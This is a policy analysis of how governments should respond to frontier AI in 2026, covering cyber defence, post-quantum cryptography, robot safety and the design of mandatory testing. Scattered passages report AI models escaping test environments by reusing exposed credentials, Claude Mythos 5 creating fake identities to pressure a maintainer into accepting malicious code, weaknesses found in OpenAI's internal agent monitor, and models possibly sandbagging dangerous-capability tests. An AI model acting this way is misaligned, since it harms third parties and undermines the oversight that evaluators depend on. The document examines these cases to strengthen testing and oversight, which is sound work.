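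Many hardware devices check that an update is genuine using an algorithm fixed in a chip, which the owner may be unable to change. A government that buys such a device in 2026 may have to replace it early. Purchasing rules therefore come first. From 1 January 2027, new US national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Before the December warning, an executive order had moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030.

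Officials and companies differ on how quickly everyone else should act. The NSA and two other US bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", and Horne recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods that protect most web traffic and online banking, could be at risk. Cloudflare sells security services, but Prince's advice is consistent with the official view if the weakness is real and still hard to exploit. A small business can mostly rely on its suppliers' updates, but a bank or a ministry has to find the cryptography in its own systems, which can take years.

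In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two new standards at the centre of the US plan. Otto reports that the method does not break them in practice, but that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in their long-term mathematical security. Organisations should still move to the new standards, because the older algorithms are at more urgent risk, but they should buy systems that let them change algorithms again. Many web services already combine an old algorithm with a new one when they set up a connection, so that an attacker has to break both.

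### The reported request to pause research

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) says the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) compared the effort to a secret regulatory regime. On 8 December the agency denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

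*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographer and MIT professor Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing research into breaking cryptography. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure, but says that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. A pause would clearly help if it kept dangerous knowledge from spreading while organisations replaced their algorithms, though she says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she does not think the findings show that current encryption is failing. She co-founded a company that sells encryption technology, but her argument doesn't depend on its products.

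The length of the migration supports her argument. If the chance of somebody else finding the same weakness were 5% each month, it would be 84% over three years. A pause of a few months would cover only a small part of the time until 2030. It would also delay the discovery of flaws in the replacements, and governments need to know about those flaws before they finish the installation.

Withholding the details of an attack is easier to defend than stopping the research. The two companies are withholding details and testing what new models can do against cryptography before release, so that experts have time to respond. However, withholding details prevents outsiders from checking the findings. Giving the NSA control of the work also creates a conflict of interest, because the agency both protects American secrets and collects foreign ones. It could have a reason to keep a weakness secret and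 use it. An independent panel of cryptographers with security clearance could check the results and press for disclosure once fixes exist.

### Early access for defenders

Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting access to a model at first. Anthropic's 50 or so partners had Claude Mythos Preview about two months before the public could use a comparable model. Tidy's *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* describes the aim as helping governments, technology giants and banks secure their systems.

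OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to approved security teams in November, two months after GPT-6 Astra became public. The teams did not get access before the public did, so the main benefit is probably that they can do security work that the public version's safeguards would block.

Early access favours large organisations because they are the most likely to qualify and already employ engineers who can judge what a model finds. Smaller organisations still benefit when a partner repairs software that everyone uses, if they install the update. But those repairs do not correct mistakes in their own set-up, like the chain of weaknesses that AISI found in its own cloud platform. A hospital is unlikely to fix such mistakes by applying for a restricted model, and would gain more from a government service that searched its systems and helped to repair them.

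Restrictions also give governments less time to prepare when several developers have similar capabilities. The defence think tank RUSI argues that Mythos is one example of a class of capability that will probably spread, citing an OpenAI model for security work and progress reported by the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group. A government that plans around a single developer's release could lose most of its warning time if a rival developer releases a similar model.

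### Governments' own capacity

Britain has begun to use AI to look for security flaws in its own networks. A four-week trial called Project DROMOS grew into a search of live government systems and found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. Martin's report on the NCSC's plans also describes a £70 million centre to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents. These figures don't include the number of flaws repaired. Repairs were slow under Project Glasswing, so the time from discovery to repair would be a better measure of progress than the number of findings.

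In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the institute and the NCSC describe using AI to find weaknesses, detect intruders and automate the response. The response is the hardest task to delegate because a defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's records could harm patients, whereas an attacker loses little if its agent crashes a server. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). The NCSC's annual report is more optimistic. It predicts that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems, but only with investment and clear direction.

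Governments also need staff who can check what developers tell them. The NCSC could confirm that the December cryptography findings were valid because it has its own experts. Many smaller countries would have had to rely on the companies' claims. Reorganisation can put such expertise at risk. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that in July the new British government disbanded the science and technology department, where AISI had been based, and that peers pressed ministers on AI funding and strategy. AISI continued its work and published the Zero Energy results less than five months later.

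#### Incident reports and emergency plans

Incident-reporting rules are usually based on damage to a victim, so they can miss early warnings. Martin reports that in security tests over the summer, AI models from four large developers got into systems outside the test, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Governments should want such cases reported even when nobody suffers a loss, because they show what models do outside the limits of a test. Some US state testing laws already require large developers to report certain safety incidents. Britain's bill, as introduced, would require operators of essential services to report a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72.

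Emergency plans look weaker. In November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* found British plans largely out of date because they prepare for one crisis at a time. The committee wants regular stress tests across several sectors at once and a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). Kelly's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (2026) reports that 47% of MPs surveyed by the security company NCC Group thought the country unprepared for a major attack on infrastructure. NCC Group sells protection against such attacks, and its survey measures MPs' opinions, not preparedness itself. The committee's inquiry is better evidence, but it didn't test the plans in practice either.

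An exercise should include many simultaneous attacks, because a country can suddenly run out of specialists to help victims, and an exercise with one victim would not show this. Suppose the specialists can handle 20 serious incidents a month. At 15 incidents a month, every victim gets help at once. If AI doubled that to 30, the queue would grow by ten a month, and after six months 60 organisations would be waiting.

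Attacks by agents could also cause a crisis between states. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could help if an agent spread beyond its target, or if one country mistook a criminal's attack for the other's. The disputed evidence about who attacked Taiwan's government shows how easily such a mistake could happen. But the channel would work only if officials answered it, and according to the Pentagon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, just after American forces had shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular test calls and agreed contacts would make the new channel more credible.

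### Safety rules for robots

Rules for driverless cars are more developed. California requires permits for them, which gave it a quick way to bar Waymo from freeways. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A 2021 US federal reporting order covered crashes, but Waymo says its freeway incident involved no collision. If so, a regulator that counted only crashes would have missed it.

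Humanoid robots fall under general rules for machinery and workplaces. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers some machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning. A humanoid that balances on two legs may fall on the person who cuts its power, whereas older safety practice assumes that cutting the power makes an industrial robot safe. The International Organization for Standardization has therefore begun work on a separate standard for robots that must balance actively.

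Robots have low success rates in unfamiliar homes, which gives regulators some time to prepare. They could use it to require reports of falls, injuries and remote interventions from the first commercial trials. Without these reports, governments would have to base rules for home robots on the makers' own success rates.

### Jobs in software

If agents replace workers, programmers should be among the first affected. Companies attributed 208,000 US layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off more than a million people a month. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in parts of the technology industry.

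Layoff counts don't include the jobs that companies never advertise. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to show that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, with no similar fall among older developers. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the difference, and the data predate the agents of 2026. Even so, governments should track hiring by age and occupation, because the national unemployment rate could stay low for years while entry-level jobs disappear.

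### Which measures depend on the forecast

Governments do not have to settle the argument about AI timelines before they act. A measure that costs C is worth taking if:

p × F + (1 − p) × S > C

Here p is the chance of fast progress, F is the benefit if progress is fast and S is the benefit if it is slow. When both benefits exceed the cost, the spending is worthwhile whatever the value of p. Suppose a hospital group could replace its old equipment for £10 million, and that doing so would avoid losses of £25 million if progress is fast or £4 million if it is slow. The replacement is worthwhile only if the chance of fast progress is at least 29%. A £100,000 inventory of the same equipment would probably pay for itself either way.

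| Probably worth the cost under any forecast | Depends on fast progress |
|---|---|
| Disconnect systems that do not need internet access | Replace working equipment years early |
| Keep tested backups and rehearse recovery | Pay for enough specialists to handle many attacks at once |
| List the cryptography in use and buy systems that allow changes | Move even low-risk systems to new algorithms well before 2030 |
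| Collect reports of incidents and near misses | Let defensive agents act without human approval |
| Publish timely data on hiring by age and occupation | Retrain large numbers of programmers |

The measures in the second column still need some preparation now. A government can agree prices with suppliers, draft emergency powers and train reserve staff for much less than the full measures would cost. It can also decide which test result would trigger the spending. A good trigger would be a closed model defeating an active security team on a realistic network, because the government would then have perhaps four months before anyone could download a similar model.

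## The design of testing regimes

Governments can act on test results only if someone has run suitable tests, and few laws required them in 2026. The United States relied on an unpublished voluntary framework, and Britain relied on agreements with developers. Laws in the European Union and several American states mostly make developers assess and report their own risks. The year's main tests offer many lessons for a stronger regime, but companies, officials and their critics disagree about whether testing should be compulsory and who should decide what happens after a bad result.

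### What existing rules require

The US framework comes from the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary channel for developers to work with the government before release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release and share the model early with selected operators of critical infrastructure. Mondaq reports that the administration had considered a 90-day review. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

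Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone and restored them only on 1 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and that the administration cleared it for a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026).

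Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answers matter to Britain because AISI mostly tests American models. Its access depends on voluntary agreements and can be brief; it had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days.

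The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU must document it. The developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market.

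The American state laws focus on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the duties in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers the audits Illinois has added.

| Regime | Who must take part | Main requirements | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Nobody, formally | Early government access to models that the NSA designates | Up to 30 days before release |
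| AISI's agreements | Nobody | Access for testing, as agreed with each developer | Often before release |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Documentation for all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the most powerful | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
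| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The state laws leave the choice of tests largely to the developer. An auditor in Illinois may be able to confirm that a company followed its own safety framework even if the framework calls for weak tests.

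### When to test

Most rules centre on public release, but a model can do harm before then. OpenAI's models were still in testing when they got into Hugging Face's systems in July. Some strong models may never be released, and a regime that tested models only at release would miss them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

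California partly covers this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants governments to see more of this internal use and to be able to investigate serious incidents. Summaries also go out of date. Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to 15 July, and METR's review of the report's section on automated research appeared on 5 November. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have doubled between those dates, so METR's agreement that the July models posed a low risk is weak evidence about the models Anthropic was using by November.

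Full testing before any internal use would be impractical, because developers must run a model to find out what it can do, and a single training run produces many checkpoints. A model could instead undergo a short test in a sealed environment before its developer gives it internet access or lets it work on internal systems, and the full set of tests before release.

Thirty days is long enough for that full set if the tests already exist, but far too short to build new ones, so evaluators need to finish them before they receive the model. METR needs one to two weeks for a careful time-horizon measurement, and evaluators can run many hacking attempts in parallel. That leaves about two weeks for the developer to repair weak safeguards and for evaluators to test them again.

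One round of tests isn't enough. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones twice as often as the first and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. A better scaffold can also raise scores without any change to the model. GPT-6 Astra's scores on simulated robot tasks, for example, varied widely with the scaffold. Evaluators should therefore repeat the tests whenever a developer's own benchmark scores rise by an agreed amount, and at fixed intervals even if they don't. At a 3.6-month doubling time, time horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months, 3.2-fold in six and tenfold in a year, so the results of a yearly audit would be out of date long before the next one.

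### What to test

Evaluators need to run hacking tests with safeguards on and off, because the two scores support different decisions. A high score with safeguards off means theft of the parameters would be dangerous, so the developer needs strong security. A high score with safeguards on is a reason to delay the release or restrict who can use the model. For an open-weight model, only the score with safeguards off matters much. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish the parameters, so a government that tests only after release cannot recall a model it finds dangerous.

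Cost is a poor reason for a tight token budget. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per solve, 12 attempts on Zero Energy would cost about $5,100, far less than the months of specialist work needed to build such a range. Evaluators should also give the model the tools a capable attacker would use, and report which tools they provided.

Testing can cover a developer's own controls as well as its models, and can then find flaws that no test of the model alone would reveal. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

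The US benchmarking process covers only hacking and is classified. Secrecy stops developers from training on the tasks, but it also stops outsiders from finding errors in them. OpenAI's audit found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken, and it examined public tasks that anyone could have checked. Officials could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by keeping current tasks secret and publishing old ones when they replace them.

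Tests can also cause harm. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's account of an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Evaluators sometimes want a model to have internet access for realism, but simulated websites and people are safer, especially when the model's safeguards are off.

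### How much harder than today's models a test must be

A test that suits today's best model will be too easy by the time anyone finishes building it. Headroom is how far the hardest tasks exceed what the best model can do when construction starts. If models improve at a steady exponential rate, the headroom needed is:

headroom = 2^((months to build + months of use) / doubling time in months)

A test suite that takes five months to build and must stay useful for another 12 has to allow for 17 months of progress. If models' horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double 4.7 times in that period, so the suite needs headroom of about 26 times. With the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for hacking in February, it needs about 12 times.

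| Doubling time | Headroom needed | Longest task needed if the best model starts at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 26 times | About 1,060 hours, or half a work year |
| 4.7 months | 12 times | About 490 hours, or 12 work weeks |

This example illustrates the design problem and is not a forecast. The rates may change, and task length may not measure difficulty in the same way at that scale. But it does show why new tests last such a short time. A suite with fourfold headroom would last only 7.2 months from the start of construction, or about two months after its completion.

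Timing people on such long tasks would be expensive. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. At $100 an hour, four attempts at a 1,060-hour task would cost over $420,000 and take each person half a year. Evaluators will probably have to estimate how long people would take, or make tasks harder without making them longer, for example by adding defenders who respond to an attack.

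Test designers can also build tests faster. Cutting construction from five months to two would reduce the headroom needed at the faster rate from 26 times to 15 times. A cyber range made from reusable parts would help, because designers could replace a solved section or strengthen its defences without starting again. Governments should fund this as continuous work, because a benchmark funded by a one-off grant might be obsolete within a year.

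### What inside access bought METR

Outside testers have so far had their deepest access at a developer's invitation. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating shows what such access can achieve. According to METR's summary, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for different kinds of training and the company's forecasts for a future model. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

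Anthropic's private report on how much AI had sped up its research was less reassuring than the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. In private, it put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Because two is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the public had a strong interest in knowing about this difference, but only someone with the private report could have found it.

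#### What readers could not check

Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence, but METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern because publishing better training methods would help everyone build stronger models sooner.

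The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottleneck details are probably the most serious loss, because METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, and forecasters would have liked to check that finding more than almost any other. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

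Earlier projects involved much less secrecy. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that none of the redactions from METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise says it has no important redactions other than any noted in the text. The four companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The October assessment dealt with how Anthropic builds its models, which is much more commercially sensitive. Deeper access may therefore lead to conclusions that are better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

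Anthropic also controlled the project's scope. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. An evaluator with legal powers could have insisted on completing the check.

#### How independent METR is

METR took no payment for the work, but it had other conflicts of interest. Anthropic supplied free tokens, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could lose it future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

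Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that the company can revoke any authority METR has. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks rules like those for accountants would disqualify many of METR's evaluators.

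METR's record makes it hard to argue that it can't be critical. In May, METR (2026) publicly said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of the report's staff survey, among other faults. Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later. The objection about authority is much stronger, because a company that tolerates criticism now could stop doing so when more money is at stake. Two and a half full-time-equivalent staff is also very few for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

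Giving outsiders deep access also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds a developer's most valuable secrets needs security close to the developer's own, which few non-profits can afford.

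A regulator could solve several of these problems by choosing the evaluator and paying for the work through a levy on all large developers. A few officials could read the full report by default, while the public received the redacted version. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the Anthropic evidence, which would achieve something similar for this one report. If evaluators could also appeal against redactions, developers would have less reason to remove material that was merely embarrassing.

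Making audits compulsory would not resolve the lack of agreement on what to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove wrong. This is less of a problem for hacking, where an evaluator can see whether an agent took over a network, so mandatory testing could reasonably start there.

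### What a result should trigger

A test has little effect on safety if nobody has decided what to do about the result. The companies themselves set the main published thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking and Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in research speed. Each company also judges whether it has crossed its own thresholds.

A rule that sets a threshold needs to state whether the central estimate or the upper end of the interval counts, because otherwise the developer can choose after seeing the data. On the benchmark index that METR used, the central estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, just below Anthropic's threshold of two, but the upper end was well above it.

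The right choice depends on the cost of the response. Extra testing or a private warning to cyber agencies costs little, so even a plausible sign of danger should be enough to trigger it. Blocking a release is expensive and should require stronger evidence. For hacking, a government might adopt triggers like these:

| Test result | Response |
|---|---|
| One complete attack on a realistic network without defenders | Warn cyber agencies and test against an active security team |
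| One complete attack despite an active security team | Restrict access to approved defenders for a fixed period |
| Ordinary users can get most of the same ability with safeguards on | Delay public release until the developer repairs the safeguards |
| An open-weight model beats an active security team | Block publication of the parameters |

If a trigger depends on a single success, evaluators need to run enough attempts to detect a model that succeeds only rarely. Suppose a model can complete an attack 5% of the time. Ten attempts would all fail 60% of the time, while 59 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 59 attempts would cost about $10,000. These probabilities assume that attempts are independent, but agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, so evaluators should also use several different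 networks.

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities shouldn't automatically clear a model, since the model may have failed on purpose or the evaluators may have set up the test badly. The score should count only if the evaluators can show that the set-up was sound, for example by running an older model on the same tasks and reproducing its known score.

### Why robots need different tests

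Showing that a robot rarely fails takes far more trials than showing that a model is capable of dangerous hacking, for which a single success is enough. As a rule of thumb, if a machine completes n trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a driverless car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles would therefore take about 300 million miles without a death, which is more than Waymo had driven by June 2026 and more than any test before release could cover.

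Regulators have to let robots into service in stages. California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and deploying them to the public. A home robot could go through similar stages. To show that the robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 hours of work, its maker would need 30,000 hours without an injury. A hundred robots working eight hours a day, each with a supervisor, would reach that in 38 days. The maker should count each injury prevented by a supervisor as a failure, because otherwise the supervisor's skill will make the robot look safer than it is.

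Rare situations hardly affect a record of miles driven or hours operated, but regulators can test some of them directly by staging a road closure on a test track or putting a child-sized dummy in a robot's path. Reports of near misses after release can reveal situations that nobody thought to stage, as Waymo's freeway closure did.

A safety record is weaker evidence after a software update, because the new version may behave differently from the one used to build the record. A maker could first install the update on a small part of its fleet and compare incident rates before updating the rest. This might still miss rare failures, so large changes to the driving or control model should require some further supervised testing.

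Recalls work for robots, which gives regulators one advantage. They can order a maker to update, restrict or switch off machines already in use, as long as the machines stay connected. A restriction can be narrow, as when California banned freeway driving but the cars kept running on city streets. A language model's safeguards need to be tested on the robot it controls, because models refused harmful requests much less often when controlling robots.

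### The dispute over mandatory testing

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes federal legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so the proposals would bind his own company.

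Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it would be infeasible and would let authoritarian countries build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would be a real constraint because it is about one release cycle. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 69 days after that. At a 3.6-month doubling time, horizons would otherwise grow by 50% to 80% during the wait. Evaluators would have enough time to run a full set of tests and study a surprising result. The delay could also use up much of a leading company's advantage over open-weight developers, who trail by four to seven months on hacking. How much the rule slowed companies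 down would depend on whether the law counted many small improvements together as one "much stronger" model. If it didn't, a company could avoid the wait by making smaller improvements between releases.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that rules serve the companies they are supposed to control, for instance by imposing costs that only large firms can afford. Anthropic does have a strong interest in the outcome, as well as the staff and money to meet demanding rules.

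But the details of the plan don't fit the charge well. A mandatory wait would most hurt the company with the best model, and Anthropic was leading or close to it. The plan also keeps companies fully liable, whereas an established company would normally seek protection from liability. Congress could reduce the remaining risk by exempting small developers, as the revenue thresholds in California and New York do, but a small company with a very dangerous model would then escape the rules.

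In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's earlier September essay on different grounds. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, least of all with the leading company in charge. This is a good argument against letting Anthropic design the tests or choose the evaluators, but not against compulsory testing by someone else.

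#### Voluntary testing

Voluntary testing can start quickly and adapt as models change. AISI examined both Astra models although no law required OpenAI to cooperate. Developers may also speak more openly to a tester that can't punish them.

The weakness of voluntary testing is that companies can refuse, shorten the access or withdraw a topic, as Anthropic did with its computing. Another problem with the US version is that participation may not be voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order in effect created a preapproval system, and the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 supports this. A company in this position carries most of the burdens of a licensing system but has no published criteria to meet and no clear way to appeal.

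#### Licensing

A formal licence would give the government a clear power to stop a dangerous release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order contains the basis of a workable system and that its main failing is that it isn't mandatory. Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed compulsory licensing without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. But for three weeks, the June export controls had a similar effect under existing law.

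The best argument against licensing is that it could give too much power to whoever grants the licences. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could extract concessions, including limits on the content a model may produce, from a company whose revenue depends on its approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress also worries about abuse, such as a president allowing only one political party early access to a new model. But it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

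Both groups object mainly to discretion, which a good law can limit. The law could name the tests in advance, set a deadline after which a developer may release the model unless the government gives reasons, and guarantee a quick court hearing. Open-weight models may need such protections anyway. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing of model parameters should include free-speech safeguards, even though it is unclear whether parameters count as speech.

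#### Company transparency

Another approach is to make companies publish what they know and add stronger rules once the evidence supports them. Amodei used to favour starting this way, with laws like California's and New York's, because badly designed rules can become "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that someone who expects very powerful AI within one or two years can't expect governments to have time for several rounds of legislation. Amodei largely conceded this in his November proposals.

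How much transparency reveals also depends on the company's wording, as the two versions of Anthropic's risk report showed. Any regime still needs transparency, because incident reports can reveal dangers that no evaluator thought to test for, and published frameworks give auditors something to check.

The case for compulsory access is stronger than the case for a broad licence. Evaluators have useful tests for hacking and mainly lack guaranteed time with the models. For many of the other risks a licence would cover, they have no settled tests. A narrow law could require developers to give evaluators access for hacking tests before release, and let the government delay a model for a fixed period if it met a published condition. Congress could add other risks as the tests for them improved. American law could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a comparable open-weight model, so evaluators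 would also need to test such models as soon as they appeared and pass the results to defenders.
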